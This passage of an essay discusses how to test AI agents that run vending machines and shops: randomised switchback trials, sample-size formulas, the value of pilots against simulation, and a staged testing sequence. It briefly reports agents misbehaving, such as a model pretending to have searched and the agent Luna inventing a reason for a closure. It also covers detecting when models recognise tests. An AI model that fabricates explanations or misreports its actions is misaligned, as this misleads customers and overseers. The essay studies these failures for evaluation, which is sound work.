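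The fastest design assigns each conversation to a set-up at random. Claudius already runs as parallel branches, so one branch could need a manager's approval while another did not. A month could provide hundreds of assignments. However, customers would compare the answers they got. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports on trials at an online retailer, lists information passing between customers in different groups as a possible problem, and this is almost certain to happen in a shared office channel. Assigning customers instead of conversations would at least stop people from opening new threads until they reached the more lenient branch.

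Shared stock can even reverse the result. Suppose a shop has ten cubes that cost $60 each. The lenient branch sells them for $65 and the strict branch asks $80, so customers buy all ten from the lenient branch, which makes a profit of $50 while the strict branch makes nothing. Yet a shop that was strict with everyone might have sold eight cubes at $80 and made $160. Tannenbaum, whose trial randomly assigned visitors to sales agents on 100 websites, had a similar problem on hotel sites, where a room booked through one agent was unavailable to the others. Tannenbaum recorded when rooms sold out and repeated the analysis without those dates. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells one of the agents, so there is good reason to distrust the trial's results, though its design is still worth considering.

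### A complete design for four machines

For four machines, the best choice is probably a switchback that runs on all of them, with two in each set-up at any time, so that a holiday or a heatwave affects both set-ups. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) reports that balancing several units like this makes a trial more efficient.

The hypothesis is that an AI manager like Seymour changes a machine's weekly profit. It allows for a change in either direction because Anthropic suspected its shop had succeeded despite its manager. The machines are in four companies, with separate stock and chat channels.

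Each period lasts three weeks, and the periods come in pairs. Before each pair, a random draw picks two machines to have the manager in the first period, and the other two have it in the second. The first four periods might look like this.

| Weeks | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C | Machine D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Manager | No manager | No manager | Manager |
| 4–6 | No manager | Manager | Manager | No manager |
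| 7–9 | No manager | Manager | No manager | Manager |
| 10–12 | Manager | No manager | Manager | No manager |

The trial has eight pairs and lasts 48 weeks. Each draw has six possible results, so there are 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) possible schedules. Someone outside the project should make all the draws in advance and hide them from the people who approve purchases, because they might be stricter if they knew no manager was at work.

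The first week of each period is a rest week, when the shop stays open but its profit doesn't count. Staff complete outstanding orders on the terms that customers accepted, count the stock and remove anything that is not on a standard list. The agent keeps separate notes for each set-up, because it might otherwise keep following the manager's advice after the manager has gone. One week may not be long enough for customers to forget what the previous set-up allowed. If the manager's effect is clearly larger in the third week than in the second, the old set-up's influence is probably still fading.

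The outcome is each machine's profit in each counted week. Profit is sales minus the cost of goods, refunds, store credits, missing stock, human help and model usage, including the manager's own. The figures come from payment records, retailers' confirmations and stock counts. A refund within 30 days counts against the week of the original sale, so a manager cannot improve its results by delaying refunds until the next period.

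Andon Labs should publish these rules before the trial starts. Jabarian and Henkel did this for their job-interview trial in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, a plan dated 7 March 2025. Without such a plan, researchers can look at several outcomes and emphasise the one they like. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell but refunds rose, so researchers could have reported either an improvement or a decline. The choice of outcome also mattered in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju, 2025), an experiment with 2,234 people. Teams of a person and an AI made 50% more advertisements per worker than all-human teams, but the all-human teams made better images.

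The trial ends after 48 weeks, and nobody compares the profits before then. If the researchers checked at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%. A machine can stop early only for safety, for example after an unlawful order or a loss of more than $500 in a week. Its weeks still count under their randomly assigned set-up, because dropping them would hide the most important failures. Tannenbaum followed the same principle after unauthorised discount offers led to pauses on two websites.

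All four machines use the same fixed version of the same model. If the developer withdraws that version, all four switch to the same new one together at the start of a pair. Every pair contains both set-ups on every machine, so the timing of the change cannot bias the comparison between them. Comparing the pairs before and after the change would also give a rough idea of whether better models need a manager less.

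The researchers subtract each machine's average profit without the manager from its average with the manager in every pair, which gives 32 differences. They average these and, as in the Indian trial, use a permutation test to see how often other possible schedules would have given an average at least as far from zero.

### How many weeks it would take

The length of the trial comes from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of δ dollars when weekly profits have a standard deviation of σ dollars, each set-up needs about

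n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

machine-weeks. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

If profits vary by $100 and the manager changes them by $50, n is 15.7 × 4, or about 63 machine-weeks per set-up. The two set-ups need 126 machine-weeks, which takes four machines about 32 weeks. If one week in three is a rest period, the trial takes 48 weeks and gives each set-up 64 counted machine-weeks.

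An effect of $50 would be very large for a machine that sells at most a few hundred dollars' worth of goods a week, as Andon Labs' machines probably did in 2025. Detecting an effect of $25 would take 252 machine-weeks for each set-up and, with rest periods, more than three and a half years. A null result after 48 weeks would therefore not rule out that a manager helps a little.

The trial also needs to be longer if one week's profit resembles the next. If the two counted weeks of a period have a correlation of ρ, n must be 1 + ρ times as large. With a correlation of 0.3, n rises from 63 to 82, and the trial takes 66 weeks. Lasting differences between busy and quiet offices do not lengthen the trial further, because the design compares each machine with itself. Andon Labs could estimate σ and ρ from its existing sales records before committing to a date.

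### From four offices to others

Even a clear result would apply first to the four offices in the trial. List gives the example of a retailer that runs an experiment on its customers in Atlanta in 2026. Applying the result to customers in Phoenix in 2030 requires a further argument, which random assignment in Atlanta does not provide.

Sites that agree to take part are often unusual. Tannenbaum found many of the websites in the trial through his or her own network of clients and agencies, and favoured businesses whose customers ask a lot of questions. Companies that agree to host an AI shop are probably more curious about AI than most, and their staff may be keener to tease it. Levitt and List describe a related concern that people who join a small trial may differ from those who would take part in a full-scale programme. Andon Labs could invite a random sample of offices and report how many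 refused.

Researchers with only a few sites can easily miss exceptions. List cites a project that tested 28 psychological effects at 36 sites. If an effect held at 30 of those sites and failed to appear at the other six, four sites picked at random would all show it about 47% of the time, and the researchers would have no hint that it ever failed. Adding a fifth or sixth office would reduce this risk, but running the same four for another year would not.

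Expanding a business can also change the treatment. With four machines, Andon Labs' engineers can read most of the messages and fix a strange order the same day, but they could not do that with 4,000. The trial should therefore limit human help per machine to what a large operator could provide. Otherwise it would measure the combined effect of the AI manager and its builders' attention.

### Models that change before the trial ends

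One objection to a 48-week trial is that the model will be out of date before the trial ends. Project Vend used three models in 2025. Alibaba tested its agent in August 2024, but Wang and colleagues did not report the results until May 2026. In April 2026, Tannenbaum used a fixed rule to choose GPT-5.2 as the strongest available rival, but by September GPT-6 models performed best in Andon Labs' simulated vending business.

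This is a good reason not to use a long trial to find out which model runs a shop best, since simulation can answer that question much faster, even if less realistically. The objection is weaker for questions about how to organise the work, such as whether a second agent running on the same model is a useful check on the first. The answer could well hold for several generations of models, though not for ever, since Seymour's job had already changed by June 2026.

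A trial can also be much shorter if it has more units to assign. Project Deal took a week and Alibaba's test of its agent took 17 days, because they assigned dozens or hundreds of people instead of four machines. With few machines, Andon Labs could save time by measuring something less variable than profit, such as the share of requests for a below-cost price that the agent accepts. If a manager reduced that share from 40% to 20%, about 80 independent requests in each set-up would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Four machines that each received two such requests a day would need about three weeks, not counting rest periods. The trial would take longer if colleagues copied each other's requests, and the result would not show whether the shop made more money.

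## When a real pilot is worth its cost

A real pilot is worth its cost only if somebody makes a better decision because of it. Anthropic's first shop lost a little over $200 in its first month, but that was only the trading loss. Paying the people who built, stocked and supervised the shop probably cost far more.

### What simulations and pilots cost

Published figures for the cost of simulations are incomplete. *AutoVend* gives each model's profit per dollar of model usage, from which the cost of the runs can be estimated. Managing 20 machines for 180 simulated days cost about $3 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about $240 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and all 15 runs together cost roughly $900. Backlund gave no figure for Andon Labs' own simulation but told Latent Space that rerunning the frontier models after a change is "really expensive".

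Simulations can also be fast. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a large Brazilian online bank, tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes on average. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the agent to the simulator, because data formats, logins and customer profiles had to stay consistent with the live system.

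| Cost | Simulation | Office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | About $3 to $240 per AutoVend run | No published figure |
| Engineering | No published total | Three days for the first version, no published figure since |
| Staff hours | No published figure for reading the logs | An hourly fee for restocking, amount undisclosed |
| Stock | None | The first shop started with $1,000 |
| Risk to third parties | Almost none | No published estimate |
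| Time | Under ten minutes for 100 conversations at Nubank | About five weeks for the first published results |

The three days don't include the earlier work on the simulation. The table also leaves out the customers' time, which may be the largest cost. Suppose 100 employees each spend ten minutes a week chatting with the agent, and their time is worth $100 an hour. That time would cost about $8,300 over five weeks, about 40 times what the first shop lost.

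A public shop costs much more. Andon Market's rent alone is $270,000 over its three-year lease. Delays add to the cost. Petersson told Latent Space that café permits take about four months in San Francisco, compared with two weeks in Stockholm.

### What a test is worth

If a company would launch its agent regardless of what a test found, the test can't save it any money. More generally, a test is worth at most the losses avoided by the decisions it changes, which economists call the value of information.

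Suppose a company is about to let an agent do the buying for a chain of shops. The numbers here are invented. There is a 30% chance that the agent has a serious flaw, which would cost $200,000 after launch. Simulation alone would catch the flaw 30% of the time, and adding a pilot would raise this to 60%.

Out of 100 such launches, 30 would have the flaw. Simulation would catch it in nine of them, and the pilot would catch it in another nine. Those extra nine would save $1.8 million, or $18,000 per launch. As a formula, the pilot's value is

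V = p × (d₂ − d₁) × L = 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.30) × $200,000 = $18,000

where p is the chance that the flaw exists, L is the loss it would cause, and d₁ and d₂ are the chances of catching it without and with the pilot. The pilot pays only if it costs less than $18,000, including any damage the flaw does during the pilot itself.

This assumes that the company fixes every flaw it finds, at no cost. If a fix costs $50,000, fixing each flaw saves $150,000 and the pilot is worth $13,500. If fixes are free but managers ignore half of the findings, the pilot is worth $9,000.

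The next table changes the other numbers, which are also invented.

| Situation | Chance of flaw | Loss | Caught by simulation | Caught with pilot added | Most the pilot is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | $200,000 | 30% | 60% | $18,000 |
| Lower stakes | 30% | $20,000 | 30% | 60% | $1,800 |
| Higher stakes | 30% | $2,000,000 | 30% | 60% | $180,000 |
| Familiar setting | 5% | $200,000 | 60% | 70% | $1,000 |
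| New setting | 50% | $200,000 | 10% | 50% | $40,000 |
| More simulation first | 30% | $200,000 | 50% | 65% | $9,000 |

The familiar setting might be the company's fifty-first office, where the agent is unlikely to do much that is unexpected and the simulation includes lessons from the first 50. In a new kind of business, flaws are more likely and the simulation is worse at finding them, so a pilot there is worth 40 times as much.

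In the last row, extra simulation has raised the catch rate from 30% to 50%, which is worth $12,000. A $15,000 pilot would have paid for itself before the extra simulation but not after it. A company should therefore run more simulations first if they are cheap, as AutoVend's were, though more runs help only with flaws that the simulation can contain.

The pilot's catch rate is the hardest number to estimate, and it depends on how often the flaw appears. A pilot with 500 independent conversations has a 92% chance of revealing a flaw that appears in one conversation in 200, but only a 22% chance if the flaw appears in one in 2,000.

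An office shop with $1,000 in its account can't lose $200,000, so a pilot isn't worth running just to protect the shop. The findings are valuable only if they affect a bigger decision, such as whether a developer releases a model that thousands of businesses will use.

### Arguments for and against real shops

People who build real shops say they discover things nobody thought to simulate. For example, Backlund, one of the founders, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company realized only after the office deployment that its simulation should let customers talk to the agent. Petersson wrote on a talk slide, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), that models behave differently in simulation. He suggested either making the simulation more realistic or putting the models in the real world.

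Petersson sees real shops as a stage between testing in a sandbox, which gives too little information, and releasing to everybody at once, which might one day be too dangerous. But a real shop can still be an unrealistic test. In the same interview, Petersson said that if nobody knew an AI ran a vending machine, the simulation would probably predict its results better than a machine in an AI company's office would. Backlund was less sure, because people will try to mess with any agent they can chat to.

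Designers of simulations object that you can't compare models with one shop, because that requires repeated, controlled runs. AutoVend ran each model three times in the same simulated world, and the standard deviation of Kimi K3's final assets was still 46% of their average. But all three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed-rule program, and none of the other 12 runs did, which is far more convincing than one good month in one shop.

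Petersson accepts part of this, and told Latent Space that a shop and a café are too few to establish which models make a profit. But the 15 runs all took place in one simulated world, so repeating them gives little evidence of how the models would rank in a different one.

Sceptics see one small shop as little more than a demonstration, and even Lichtenberg, whose article is mostly favourable, calls it one. A demonstration can still be valuable if it shows that something people thought impossible can be done, or reveals a danger they had overlooked.

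The sceptics' case gets stronger with each new shop, though. In early 2025, hardly anyone knew what would happen if an agent ran an office fridge. Much of that is now public, so another fridge at a technology company would probably change very few decisions. A hospital canteen or a shop that buys on credit would be a better use of the money.

### A sequence of tests

It makes sense for a company to start with the cheapest tests and use real shops to find what those tests miss. The company should move to the next stage if its agent has met a standard chosen in advance and the next stage is worth more than it costs. It should stop if the agent keeps failing, or if no result from the next stage would change its plans.

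Nubank's engineers use simulation in this way. Before each round, they decide what a new version has to achieve, then run it and the current version under the same simulated conditions. Only versions that pass can move to a trial with real customers. One version transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily in 16% of simulated conversations, down from 22.4% for the starting version. In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the bank's older agent.

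The simulated customers weren't very realistic. About 89% of real customers wrote no more than 50 words in a whole conversation, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Even so, when Alcobaça and colleagues compared four versions of the older agent, the simulation ranked the best and worst correctly and swapped only the middle two. Guessing would get the best and worst right one time in 12, so this is only moderate evidence that a rough simulation is good enough for screening. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

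**Replay** tests a new model on real past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut recorded ChatGPT conversations off after a user message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict whether different kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

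Replay also makes models less likely to notice that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues used a model to judge whether conversations were tests. It flagged at least 98.9% of conventional tests but only about 5% of real conversations, and its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

But replay can badly underestimate a problem. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had done a search, at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one.

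A shop is harder to replay than a chat because its agent uses tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the results that the old agent's tools returned, then comparing the two at each step. The replay makes no purchases and sends no emails, but if the new model looks up a different supplier, there is no recorded result to give it. In tests on programming work, Williams and colleagues had another model make up the missing results. When that model could consult the original record, the files and past tool results, a model trying to pick out the real version did no better than guessing.

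Recorded customers can't react to a new reply. Replaying a conversation could show whether a newer Claudius would refuse the last request in a long deception, but not whether the customer would then have found another way to deceive it.

In **a trial with full approval**, the agent serves real customers, but a person checks every message, price and purchase before it takes effect. When The Cognitive Revolution's host asked where a human check was most useful, Backlund's first choice was outgoing email. Reviewers should record each action they block and what it would have cost the shop. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing takes 100 minutes a day, which is manageable for a few weeks but a lot of staff time over a year. Reviewers may also stop paying attention when nearly every action is fine. Their manager can test this by slipping in some bad actions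 and counting how many get through.

**An office shop** avoids most of these approvals but keeps a limit on spending. A company can start in its own office, where the people at risk are the ones who built the agent. Andon Labs did something similar with Bengt, a version of its vending agent that works in the company's office under close monitoring, with no limits on email or spending. The founders told Latent Space that Bengt offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon in return for a good photograph to train a face-recognition model. This is funny among colleagues, but the same offer to strangers could easily break privacy law.

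A public shop should come last, because its customers, suppliers and neighbours have not agreed to take part in a test. The company should count their losses as costs of the pilot even if it never has to pay for them.

The following conditions are suggestions, and a company with more at stake should choose stricter ones.

| Stage | Move up if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent beats a fixed-rule program in nine runs out of ten | It still loses to the program after several revisions |
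| Replay | It agrees to fewer than 2% of recorded requests for a below-cost price | It keeps proposing unlawful deals or deceiving customers |
| Full approval | Reviewers block fewer than 1% of 2,000 actions in a row, none of them serious | Blocked actions do not become rarer over time |
| Office shop | Eight weeks pass without a new kind of serious failure | Losses reach a limit set in advance |
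| Public shop | It covers its full costs for six months, in which case the company can open more | The agent does harm that the company cannot put right |

### Turning failures into simulated tests

A pilot is worth more if engineers turn its failures into tests they can repeat. At Andon Market, for example, some people found the shop closed at the weekend, and its agent, Luna, said this gave the team a break. The founders told Latent Space that Luna's scheduling tool had staff scheduled to work on those days. Luna had lost track of the tool, begun to keep the schedule in its own notes, and then made up a reason for the closure.

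To turn the weekend mistake into a test, engineers could give an agent a scheduling tool with the correct rota and a note with an outdated one, then have a customer ask whether the shop opens on Saturday. The agent passes if it checks the tool. The engineers could run the test 100 times on each version of the agent, varying the dates, names and wording, to measure how often each version fails.

The test should also continue for some time after the agent corrects itself, because it may repeat the mistake. In AutoVend, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. It fixed the order, but five simulated days later it made the same four impossible requests again.

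Backlund and Petersson have begun similar work, and a talk by Petersson shows how the operating histories of their real businesses can become repeatable evaluations. Engineers may, however, adjust an agent until it passes every known test but is still just as likely to make a new kind of mistake. Whoever runs the tests should therefore hide some versions of each one from the engineers and occasionally try the agent in an unfamiliar office.

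A pilot that costs more than it would save on one launch can still be worth running if its tests can be reused. If the $200,000 flaw threatened five launches, and the pilot raised the chance of catching it by the same amount in each, the pilot would be worth up to $90,000 instead of $18,000. But if the launches belonged to different companies, the one that paid for the pilot would have to share its tests for the others to benefit, and it might not want to help its competitors.
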